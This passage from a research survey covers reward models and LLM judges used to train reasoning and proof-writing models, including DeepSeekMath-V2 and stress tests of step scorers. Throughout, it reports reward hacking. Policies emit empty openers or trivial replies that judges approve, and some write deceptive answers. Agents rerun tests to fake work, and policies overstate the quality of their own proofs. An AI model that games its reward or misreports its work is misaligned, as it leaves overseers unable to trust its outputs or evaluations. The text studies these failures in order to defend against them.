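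The experiments covered general instructions instead of mathematics and trained six small policies, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts alone. Two language models then compared each policy's responses with those it gave before training. Counting ties as half a win, the trained policies won between 52.5% and 71.4% of the time. One of them won 44.0% of comparisons against a version of its starting model trained on labelled preferences, a modest loss that the paper calls a match.

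The controls suggest that the verifier matters. One Qwen policy trained using a verifier with random weights had a 55.8% win rate against its starting model. Using the starting model as the verifier gave 63.0%, and using a larger Gemma model gave 70.0%. The Gemma model is both stronger and from another family, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

The reward pulls the policy toward text that the verifier might have written, so the method is close to distillation. Such text is often good, but it can be false. Asked for the capital of Australia, one trained policy correctly named Canberra, then falsely added that it was the country's largest city and lay on the northern coast. Another gave $x = 0$ as the solution to $3x + 10 = 5(x-2)$, but the correct solution is $x = 10$.

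The paper's runs showed no collapse, but they covered only one pass through 5,000 prompts. A verifier from another model family may not be enough to prevent collapse in longer runs, since RLME's frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma judges also came from other families.

### How much GSM8K can show

Wang's October 2026 study nearly repeats RLME's main experiment, but without the easy gains from formatting. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 policies on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions, then trained them with GRPO on the yes-or-no scores of frozen judges that saw no true answers. The study used 12 combinations of policy and judge. Judges approved more and more solutions in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded this. But accuracy on new problems with greedy decoding, averaged across runs, never rose by more than four points in any combination.

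Training on true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so there was something left to learn. (The smaller policy gained nothing detectable even from true answers.) The results for the smaller policy, which began at 33%, depended strongly on the judge:

| Judge | Accuracy after 150 steps | Solutions approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 2% | 62% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% |
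| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% |

Stronger judges did less harm, but even the best of these didn't improve the policy. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when Wang sampled at random, but by only a statistically insignificant 3.5 points with greedy decoding. Its random samples had become more like its greedy answers, the same sharpening seen with majority votes. RLME's accuracy curves appear to come from random samples taken during training, so sharpening may explain part of their rise too. However, Wang's policies were smaller and older than RLME's, and a stronger model might judge its own work better.

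Wu and colleagues show why success on familiar problems may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, which it already knew well, and on logic puzzles, which it could hardly solve. In mathematics, training with majority voting raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 69.4%, almost as high as the 71.0% it reached with correct answers. On the puzzles, training with correct answers raised its score from 1.5% to 42.6%, but majority voting raised it only to 2.8%. They didn't test a judge, which might do better than a vote. Still, a model that already solves 88% of GSM8K with a good prompt is working on familiar problems, and training without answer keys would be most useful on problems the model can hardly solve.

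Shen and colleagues also tested harder problems, training Qwen3-0.6B for the AIME competitions with the larger Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. Averaged over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams, accuracy began at 12.4%. Training on 919 older AIME problems with answer checks left it at 12.3%, while training on them with the judge raised it to 13.9%. Adding about 14,000 unlabelled problems raised the judge-trained model to 15.6%, and combining the judge with answer checks gave 17.5%. The judge has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy, so these gains may be largely distillation and don't show that a model could improve on hard problems by judging itself.

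## DeepSeekMath-V2: judging proofs that have no final answer

Most problems in the preceding experiments had known answers, so developers could compare a judge's reward with an answer check. Proofs can't be checked this way, because a good attempt and a worthless one both end with the statement to be proved, such as "there are infinitely many primes", and differ only in the argument for it.

DeepSeek built a system for such problems in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and, when asked to check proofs, often approve ones with obvious flaws. An untrained judge would therefore give poor rewards, so the team trained the judge first.

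### One score from a list of faults

The judge, which DeepSeek calls the *verifier*, receives the problem, the proof and a general grading guide, but no reference solution. It works through the important or doubtful steps, explains any errors, and ends with a score:

- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if it is generally correct but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 if it has a fatal error or a severe gap

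The verifier looks for faulty steps, as a step judge does, but the policy receives a single score for the whole proof.

To get training data, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a random sample. The verifier's training was therefore free of reference solutions but not of human labels. The team used GRPO with the reward

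$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,(1 - |s' - s|),$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score, $s$ is the mathematician's, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. Calling a worthless proof perfect earns nothing, and scoring it 0.5 earns half the reward.

### Checking the criticisms

This reward has a loophole because it depends only on the score, not on the reasons for it. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and a mathematician scores the proof 0. A verifier that misses this error but flags a sound step elsewhere can also score the proof 0. It then gets the full reward, so training reinforces the false criticism.

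Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, which checks the verifier's criticisms. Mathematicians rated some of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained the meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The team then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. An analysis whose criticisms are all invented gets no reward, even if it scores the proof correctly, and one that mixes real and invented faults gets at most half the full reward.

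The meta-verifier is instructed to check only the faults an analysis reports. If the analysis reports none, the meta-verifier must accept it, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the mathematician's score penalizes a missed error.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The team measured this improvement with the same meta-verifier they had trained the verifier to satisfy, so part of the rise may not reflect better criticism. The meta-verifier also did little to improve the main reward signal, because the policy's reward depends mostly on the score, which was no more accurate. Better criticisms are more useful for revising proofs and labelling new ones.

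A later experiment did find a small improvement in the verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check university-level proofs. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the model rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When the reward also depended on how well the reasoning matched an expert's, it rejected 72.1%, and its acceptance of valid proofs hardly changed. The test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is probably due to a few of them. Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier had an expert's analysis to compare against.

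Even strong models often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues found that on a larger set of 888 proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones, but only 55.1% for reasons that agreed with the experts'. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore had wrong or incomplete reasons.

Rewarding only the verdict can also destabilize training. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), a verifier trained this way began repeating phrases, interrupting itself and giving abrupt verdicts, some of which were right and earned the reward. These faults often appeared shortly before training collapsed. The team added a second language model that checked for them but did not judge the mathematics. With this and other changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

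### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

When Shao and colleagues asked the policy to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the policy writes an analysis in the verifier's format and scores its own work. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big[\,0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q\,\big],$$

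where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $q$ is the meta-verification rating of the self-assessment. With the correct format and a $q$ of 1, the possible rewards include:

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
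| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect proof that the policy rates as perfect receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the policy rates it as worthless and analyzes it accurately, and 0 if the policy rates it as perfect. Because a good proof always receives more than an accurately rated worthless one, training encourages the policy to fix the faults it finds before it finishes.

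The self-assessment term has the most influence on problems that the policy can't solve. If four proofs of a problem all score 0 and only one comes with an accurate self-assessment, the rewards are 0.24, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, so it reinforces that one response as strongly as it would a lone correct proof.

However, the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and scores the proof 1, a policy that reports the error and rates its own proof 0 gets a reward of 0.76, while one that rates the same proof as perfect gets a reward of 1. Training therefore discourages the policy from reporting errors that the verifier can't find, which are the ones a human reader most needs to know about.

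The reward doesn't encourage well-calibrated doubt either. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0. Claiming it is perfect earns an average self-assessment reward of 0.144, while rating it 0.5 earns at most 0.12.

### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the policy improves, its remaining errors get harder to spot, so the verifier has to improve too. DeepSeek trained the two in rounds, starting each round with the verifier. The team then initialized the policy with the verifier's weights and trained it on the verifier's scores. The new proofs, particularly those with errors that a single check could miss, became training data for the next verifier.

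Mathematicians labelled these proofs at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure did all of the labelling:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. If an analysis reports faults, several meta-verifications check them, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them agree.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no analysis reports a valid fault, it gets 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to a mathematician.

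Suppose six of eight analyses approve a proof, one scores it 0.5 for a missing detail, and one scores it 0 because a lemma is false. If the meta-verifications confirm that the lemma is false, and the team requires only one valid analysis, the label is 0. ScalePRM's vote would have approved the proof.

The procedure relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of detecting a subtle error, at least one of 32 analyses will detect it 97% of the time, but a majority almost never will. Kong and colleagues measured the effect of a similar rule, which accepts a proof only if it passes all eight checks. This rule raised the share of invalid proofs their verifier rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

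The automatic labeling is weakest when every analysis misses an error, because the proof then gets a label of 1 and the next verifier learns to approve the same mistake. Meta-verification can't prevent this, because it removes only false alarms. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures.

### The results and who graded them

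| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | experts |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | experts |
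| 91 in-house problems | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own verifier |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | scores rise as the policy revises its proofs | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The highest human score on that Putnam exam was 90. The results from the verifier are much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its policy to score well with this verifier or earlier versions of it. The competing models had no such training, so any quirk in the verifier's scoring would favour DeepSeek.

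The competition results also required a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight analyses, preferring analyses that reported faults, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. This produced 512 new proofs per round, for up to 16 rounds. The search ended early if a proof passed all 64 checks. A single model, the final policy, both wrote and checked the proofs.

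No controlled comparison isolates how much the judge contributed as a reward, because Shao and colleagues don't train a matching policy with a different reward or without the self-assessment term. Search alone can raise scores substantially. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied DeepSeek's search method to their own 4-billion-parameter model. Its score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 40.0% to 54.0%, but it used 17 times as many tokens.

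DeepSeek reports no collapse or reward hacking. Human experts judged that the policy solved 11 of 12 Putnam problems, which it could hardly have done if it had only learned to fool its verifier. The training clearly didn't fail in the way that many of ScalePRM's runs did. But the experts saw only the highest-ranked proof from each search, and the policy's ordinary output may contain more errors that the verifier misses. It's also unclear what kept the training stable. Retraining the verifier on the policy's latest proofs is a likely reason, since most of the judges that policies hacked in earlier experiments were frozen.

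### Later proof writers

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applied the method to a general-purpose model within weeks, and a high-compute version called Speciale also reached the gold-medal threshold at IMO 2025. Other teams then began using DeepSeek's models as judges and teachers.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) trains a policy first on final answers and then on proofs, with DeepSeekMath-V2 supplying the reward for proofs. The paper warns that the proof reward is more vulnerable to "judge artifacts" than the final-answer reward, and the team added safeguards against policies that exploit formatting or malformed input to the verifier. When the average score for a problem was below 0.5, they turned the failed proofs into exercises in finding and repairing gaps. They also stored rare successful proofs so that the policy could learn from them more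 than once.

Qu and colleagues show how much a small model can gain. They first trained it to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, without removing the incorrect ones. They then used reinforcement learning, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B grading each proof from 0 to 7. This grader was not working unaided, because its prompt included a marking scheme that Gemini 3 Pro had written for the specific problem. The scores are percentages:

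| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Nearly all of the gain on IMO-ProofBench came from imitation, while reinforcement learning added 11.6 points on ProofBench. The last column is the most informative because its problems have known final answers, which the policy can't get right just by writing persuasively. The policy improved there by ten points without training on answer-only questions. Some of the gain may have come from finishing more responses, though, because the policy often rambled until it ran out of space after imitation, and reinforcement learning shortened its responses.

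A team member with experience grading AI proofs also read a sample of the solutions and found no clear reward hacking. This reviewer agreed with the automatic grades on most problems, though those grades were sometimes slightly too high. On one IMO problem, a long calculation that the reviewer judged incorrect received a much higher automatic grade than the reviewer gave it. The automatic grades came from Gemini 3 Pro, which the team used for testing, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the policy got undeserved high grades from the smaller model used to train it.

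NVIDIA's system has had the most independent test. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely followed DeepSeek's reward but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero. They ran the same search on 30 difficult problems with the model before and after reinforcement learning. A jury of three models from other companies gave it 162 of 210 points before training and 180 after. The trained model also did the checking during its own search, so better checking may account for part of the gain. They didn't train a version with the self-assessment term, so the term's value is still unknown.

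At IMO 2026, the official graders gave a system combining three versions of the model 30 of 42 points, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The system used about 4,800 GPU-hours on the six problems.

### What the graders still miss

During the competition, NVIDIA's own verifiers estimated the total at about 32 points, and the outside jury later gave about the same. Both totals were higher than the official score, entirely because of two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a blind spot that the models share. The system also had a stricter test, which accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Four problems passed, and all four received full marks from the official graders. The two overrated problems never passed, so the models gave too much partial credit but correctly identified the complete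 proofs.

On 300 proofs from the 30-problem set, the strict test accepted only 1.1% of the proofs that the jury considered incorrect, but it also rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When a proof had to pass only 14 of the 16 checks, the test accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones. Rejecting a correct proof does little harm in a search, because the proof stays in the pool and can still be submitted. But if the strict test were used as a reward, most correct proofs would receive nothing.

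One of the proofs it wrongly accepted relied on a false claim about symmetry, and a counterexample disproves the result. The proof received full marks in all 24 checks, eight from each of the three models. More checks from the same models would probably not have caught the error.

Cruder failures still occur. According to *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, language models gave credit for a submission that contained only the problem and an error message. They also routinely gave partial credit for a valid proof of an unrelated theorem, while human experts gave it zero. ScalePRM's policy exploited this weakness by appending a solved problem.

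More capable models don't reliably fix this. In tests by Kong and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was better at catching errors but rejected more than a fifth of the valid proofs, nearly always because it treated a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious fault. On a subset of doctoral-level problems, the models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78), so here too, checking a proof seems to depend on the ability to solve the problem.

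Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, compared 20 models with human graders on 48 solutions to problems from the US olympiad. They had inserted errors into correct proofs, so they knew what each grader should find. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. The solutions cover only six problems, but the result is consistent with the other tests.

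### Where AI proof writing stands

AI has now moved well beyond competition problems. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof that human experts had worked through and understood. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the full Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is about 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them.

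Alpöge wrote that proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests whether every step follows logically from the definitions and earlier results, so nobody had to trust a language model's judgment to accept it. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean's check a far more stringent test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

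Lean can also supply the reward for training. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the policy gets 1 if Lean verifies its proof and −1 if not, so training needs neither an answer key nor a judge, and writing persuasively doesn't raise the reward. But the policy has to write in Lean's formal language, and someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary prose, and those proofs still need a human or a language model to judge them.

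## Stress tests: what happens when a policy is trained hard against a step scorer

Most of the earlier researchers were trying to train a better policy and discovered the judge's flaws along the way. In a stress test, researchers look for those flaws on purpose, ideally before anyone uses the scorer for real training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested step scorers mainly by editing finished solutions to see whether the scores changed when they should, and then by training a policy on the scores alone.

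The tests covered two kinds of open discriminative PRM. Skywork's scorers estimate the chance that a solution will reach the right answer, so the team used the last step's score as the reward. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first wrong step, so the team used the lowest step score as the reward.

### Edits that should and shouldn't matter

GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the edits changed only the wording, and the other four damaged the logic or the match between the solution and its question. These are the average changes in score for the two 7-billion-parameter scorers:

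| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Adding words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Cutting words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Changing the question's numbers | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Both scorers correctly ignored changes of wording. False assumptions usually lowered Qwen's score by about 1 or hardly at all. If those were the only two outcomes, an average change of −0.78 would mean that Qwen missed 22% of the false assumptions.

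Skywork's scorer penalized false assumptions much less, perhaps partly because it was trained to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer. In one example, a solution about remainders adds the unjustified assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. The assumption doesn't change the answer, so it should have little effect on the score.

The paper gives conflicting results for swapped questions. Its text and plots show that Skywork's score usually fell by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changed, but the averages above show the opposite order. In both versions, the Qwen scorer often gave high scores to solutions to a different problem. ScalePRM's policy exploited the same weakness in a step judge by appending solved problems.

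Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing more than they verify reasoning. This conclusion fits Skywork's results better than Qwen's, because the Qwen scorer reacted strongly to changed numbers and to most false assumptions.

### Training on AIME problems

The team trained the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the AIME 2024 problems using GRPO, with a PRM's score as the only reward.

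With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, smaller than the one in the editing tests, the policy learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions. Its average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer that looks for wrong steps has nothing to penalize. Using the lowest step score as the reward also encourages the policy to write little, as it did with uPRM.

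Inputs optimized to raise the scores of flawed solutions worked far better against the small Skywork scorer than against Qwen's scorer. However, Qwen's scorer failed faster when a policy was trained against it.

### How much of the reward came from style

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork scorer had rewarded by rewording the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. If the higher scores came from better reasoning, rewording should hardly affect them.

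| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| Trained policy, as written | 0.641 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which the team attributes to style. They call the remaining 57% the content component, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. It could come from solutions that look more complete, for example.

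The 43% figure also depends on the assumption that rewording an ordinary solution does not lower its score. In the editing tests, rewording lowered scores by 0.02 on average, but those tests used the larger Skywork scorer. Rewording the untrained policy's solutions as well would have given a direct comparison.

Even allowing for this, rewording mattered much more after training than in the editing tests. The policy had probably moved toward phrasing that is rare in ordinary solutions and that the scorer overrates. A test that averages over ordinary solutions can easily miss such a weakness.

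### Why very hard problems make hacking likely

These runs were close to the worst case for a learned reward. The policy was small and could solve almost none of its 30 or so training problems, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. Answer-checked training might not have raised its accuracy either, so the evidence against the scorers is that the reward rose anyway and, in Qwen's case, that the policy stopped attempting solutions. Larger policies on easier problems had improved under uPRM and other discriminative PRMs, at least for a time.

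Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested how problem difficulty affects judge exploitation, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Their judges were language models that compared each response with the correct answer, so these runs were not reference-free. The policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and in no pair did it do the opposite.

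GRPO explains much of the difference because it gives a successful trick a larger advantage when few other responses earn a reward, as with ScalePRM's appended problems. Early in training, accepted responses had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. But the hard and easy sets came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

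The study also predicts which trick a policy will exploit first. If a policy writes a certain kind of empty reply with probability $\hat p$ and the judge wrongly accepts it with probability $q$, then among $N$ responses per training step, the expected number of rewarded tricks is

$$E = N\,\hat p\,q.$$

Lyu and colleagues use *exposure* to mean how often a trick earns a reward during training. With 256 responses per training step, a trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per step on average. One that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy will probably exploit the first trick, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

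In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the first trick to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Testing the judge alone therefore isn't enough, because the risk also depends on what the policy tends to write.

This policy almost never wrote such replies on its own. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 categories the team studied, so the team added examples to the policy's fine-tuning data. Three comparison runs without these examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The AIME policy needed no added examples, perhaps because models often begin a real solution with a sentence like the one it repeated, so it only had to learn to stop there.

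### Trivial replies that fool judges

Generative judges can also approve replies with no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them even though it had the correct answer in its prompt and only had to compare it with the reply.

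The team then tried ten trivial replies, including a blank space and a colon, on questions from five datasets. These are the shares that each judge wrongly approved:

| Judge | Average | Worst combination of reply and dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
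| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on 160,000 judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated replies added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

For the last row, the team cut 20,000 model-written solutions to their first sentence and labelled them all incorrect. Training on these truncated solutions nearly eliminated false approvals, including for trivial replies that were not in the training data. The retrained judge agreed with people about as well as the one trained without them. Ordinary training as a judge had already produced most of the improvement, cutting the average false-approval rate from 12.6% to 1.1%.

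Having judges write out their reasons did not reliably prevent false approvals. When Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason first and took a vote over five judgments, average false approvals fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model but rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, cutting the larger model's false approvals on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. A judge that sees the question may solve it and then credit the reply with its own solution. A reference-free judge can't use this remedy because it needs the question to check the solution.

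Newer models accept these replies much less often. Lyu and colleagues tried one example from each of their 14 categories on Qwen3.6-35B, which accepted essentially only one. Qwen3.8-27B accepted one reply on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12. Both models had the correct answer, so these results don't show how well they would do without it.

### Judges that reason can fail less visibly

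A judge that resists trivial replies can still be fooled by more convincing ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares judges that reason before scoring with judges that score directly. The experiments covered general instructions rather than mathematics. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, labeled the judges' training data and later evaluated the policies.

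After training, the two kinds of judge differed only modestly in how well they agreed with the larger model on a fixed test, but they differed much more when used as rewards. With judges that scored directly, the policies' rewards kept rising while the larger model's ratings fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. The larger model's ratings rose too when the judges reasoned, but the policies had learned to earn those ratings by writing deceptive responses.

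The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which neither trained the judges nor supplied the reward. When GPT-4.1 judged a creative-writing benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who used a second, stronger model to check this training run would have thought it had succeeded.

An agent's account of its own work can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting an agent's reasoning, with its actions unchanged, increased false approvals by up to 90%, and that giving judges more computation reduced the problem without eliminating it.

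### What a stress test can certify

Suppose a developer finds and repairs flaws in 96% of the categories tested. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, show that this says little about the worst flaw that remains. They built an artificial grid of 576 categories with known flaws, the worst of which had a severity of 1. A search gradually discovered the categories, and the team set the severity of each discovered one to nearly zero:

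| Categories repaired | Worst remaining flaw |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |

Coverage limits how many categories can still have serious flaws, but a single missed one can be as bad as any. A guarantee about the worst case needs stronger assumptions. Shihab and Afrin prove that

$$\text{worst remaining flaw} \le \varepsilon + L\,r,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the worst flaw left among the tested examples, $L$ limits how quickly severity can change from one example to a similar one, and $r$ is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested example. For free-form text, nobody knows how to calculate $r$ reliably.

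They also tested the Qwen scorer from *Reward Under Attack*. Starting from correct grade-school solutions, a search changed the final answer to a wrong one and made other edits to raise the score. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u-\bar r).$$

Adding five easy steps that average 0.9 to a solution whose five steps average 0.7 raises its average score from 0.7 to 0.8, but adding steps can't raise its lowest score. The search found 44 successful edits when the team averaged the step scores and only one when they took the minimum.

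Despite this result, taking the minimum does not make the scorer safe. The AIME policy earned perfect rewards from the same scorer, also using the minimum, by writing a single empty sentence. The search started from complete solutions and did not include nearly empty ones.

Shihab and Afrin then trained the scorer to give lower scores to successful edits. A new search on 54 other problems succeeded on two to four, down from eight before the repair. The largest score increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so serious flaws remained. Training on randomly generated attacks worked at least as well as training on attacks from the search. The team didn't use the repaired scorer to train a policy.

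When they tried to test a Skywork scorer, the program couldn't parse the model's output and recorded a score of zero every time, so no attack appeared to succeed. They excluded the result, but someone looking only at the count of successful attacks could have mistaken the parsing failure for robustness.

Results from a small test set can also be misleading. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge for software agents agreed with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Test length matters too. The policy that Rentschler and Roberts trained with itself as the judge collapsed only in a much longer run.

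### When the judge exploits its own reward

Judges trained by reinforcement learning can also hack their rewards. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judges to choose the better of two responses and explain why. A judge rewarded only for its choice can earn the reward by guessing, since it has just two options. Among the existing judges they examined, typically 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques.

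The team therefore added a reward for critiques that matched those written by people. At first they measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to list far too many points. If a person makes two points and the judge makes 20, including both, recall is perfect even though 90% of the judge's points don't match.

The team switched to an F1 score, which also penalizes unmatched points and would give that critique only 0.18. In longer runs, the judge began exploiting the new score by repeating the same critique. Its responses became extremely long, and the critique reward rose while its choices got worse. Repetition probably raised the reward because the model comparing the critiques counted each copy as another match. The team then instructed that model to check for repeated arguments first.

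Rewarding the judge for good critiques, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its meta-verifier, can discourage lucky guesses, but it also gives the judge another model to exploit.

### Guarding a judge with formal checks

Ordinary programs can catch some exploits that a language model misses. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to help train agents that repair software and work in a command-line terminal. The system divides an agent's work into stages, such as finding the cause of a bug and testing a fix. Lean and Python programs check whether each stage met its goals where they can, and a language model judges the rest.

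An agent can fool that judge by appearing to do the work without doing it. For example, if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can run the same test several times without changing anything. The team therefore added programs that look for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar behaviour.

These checks can only lower the reward. If $\alpha$ is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1 depending on whether the stage met its goals, each step in the stage initially earns

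$$r = \begin{cases} \alpha + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if the attempt succeeds} \\ \alpha + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

A step in a successful stage of a successful attempt earns 1.5, or −1 if a program flags it. Passing the checks earns nothing extra, so the policy has no incentive to write steps just to satisfy them. The system uses these stage rewards and penalties only when no attempts in a group succeed or at least 75% do. Otherwise, it relies on the outcome alone.

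The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the penalties. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software repairs, the model solved 56.0% of tasks with the penalties and 49.4% without them. Training without the penalties increased repeated commands by 66.8% compared with the untrained model, while the full method almost eliminated them.

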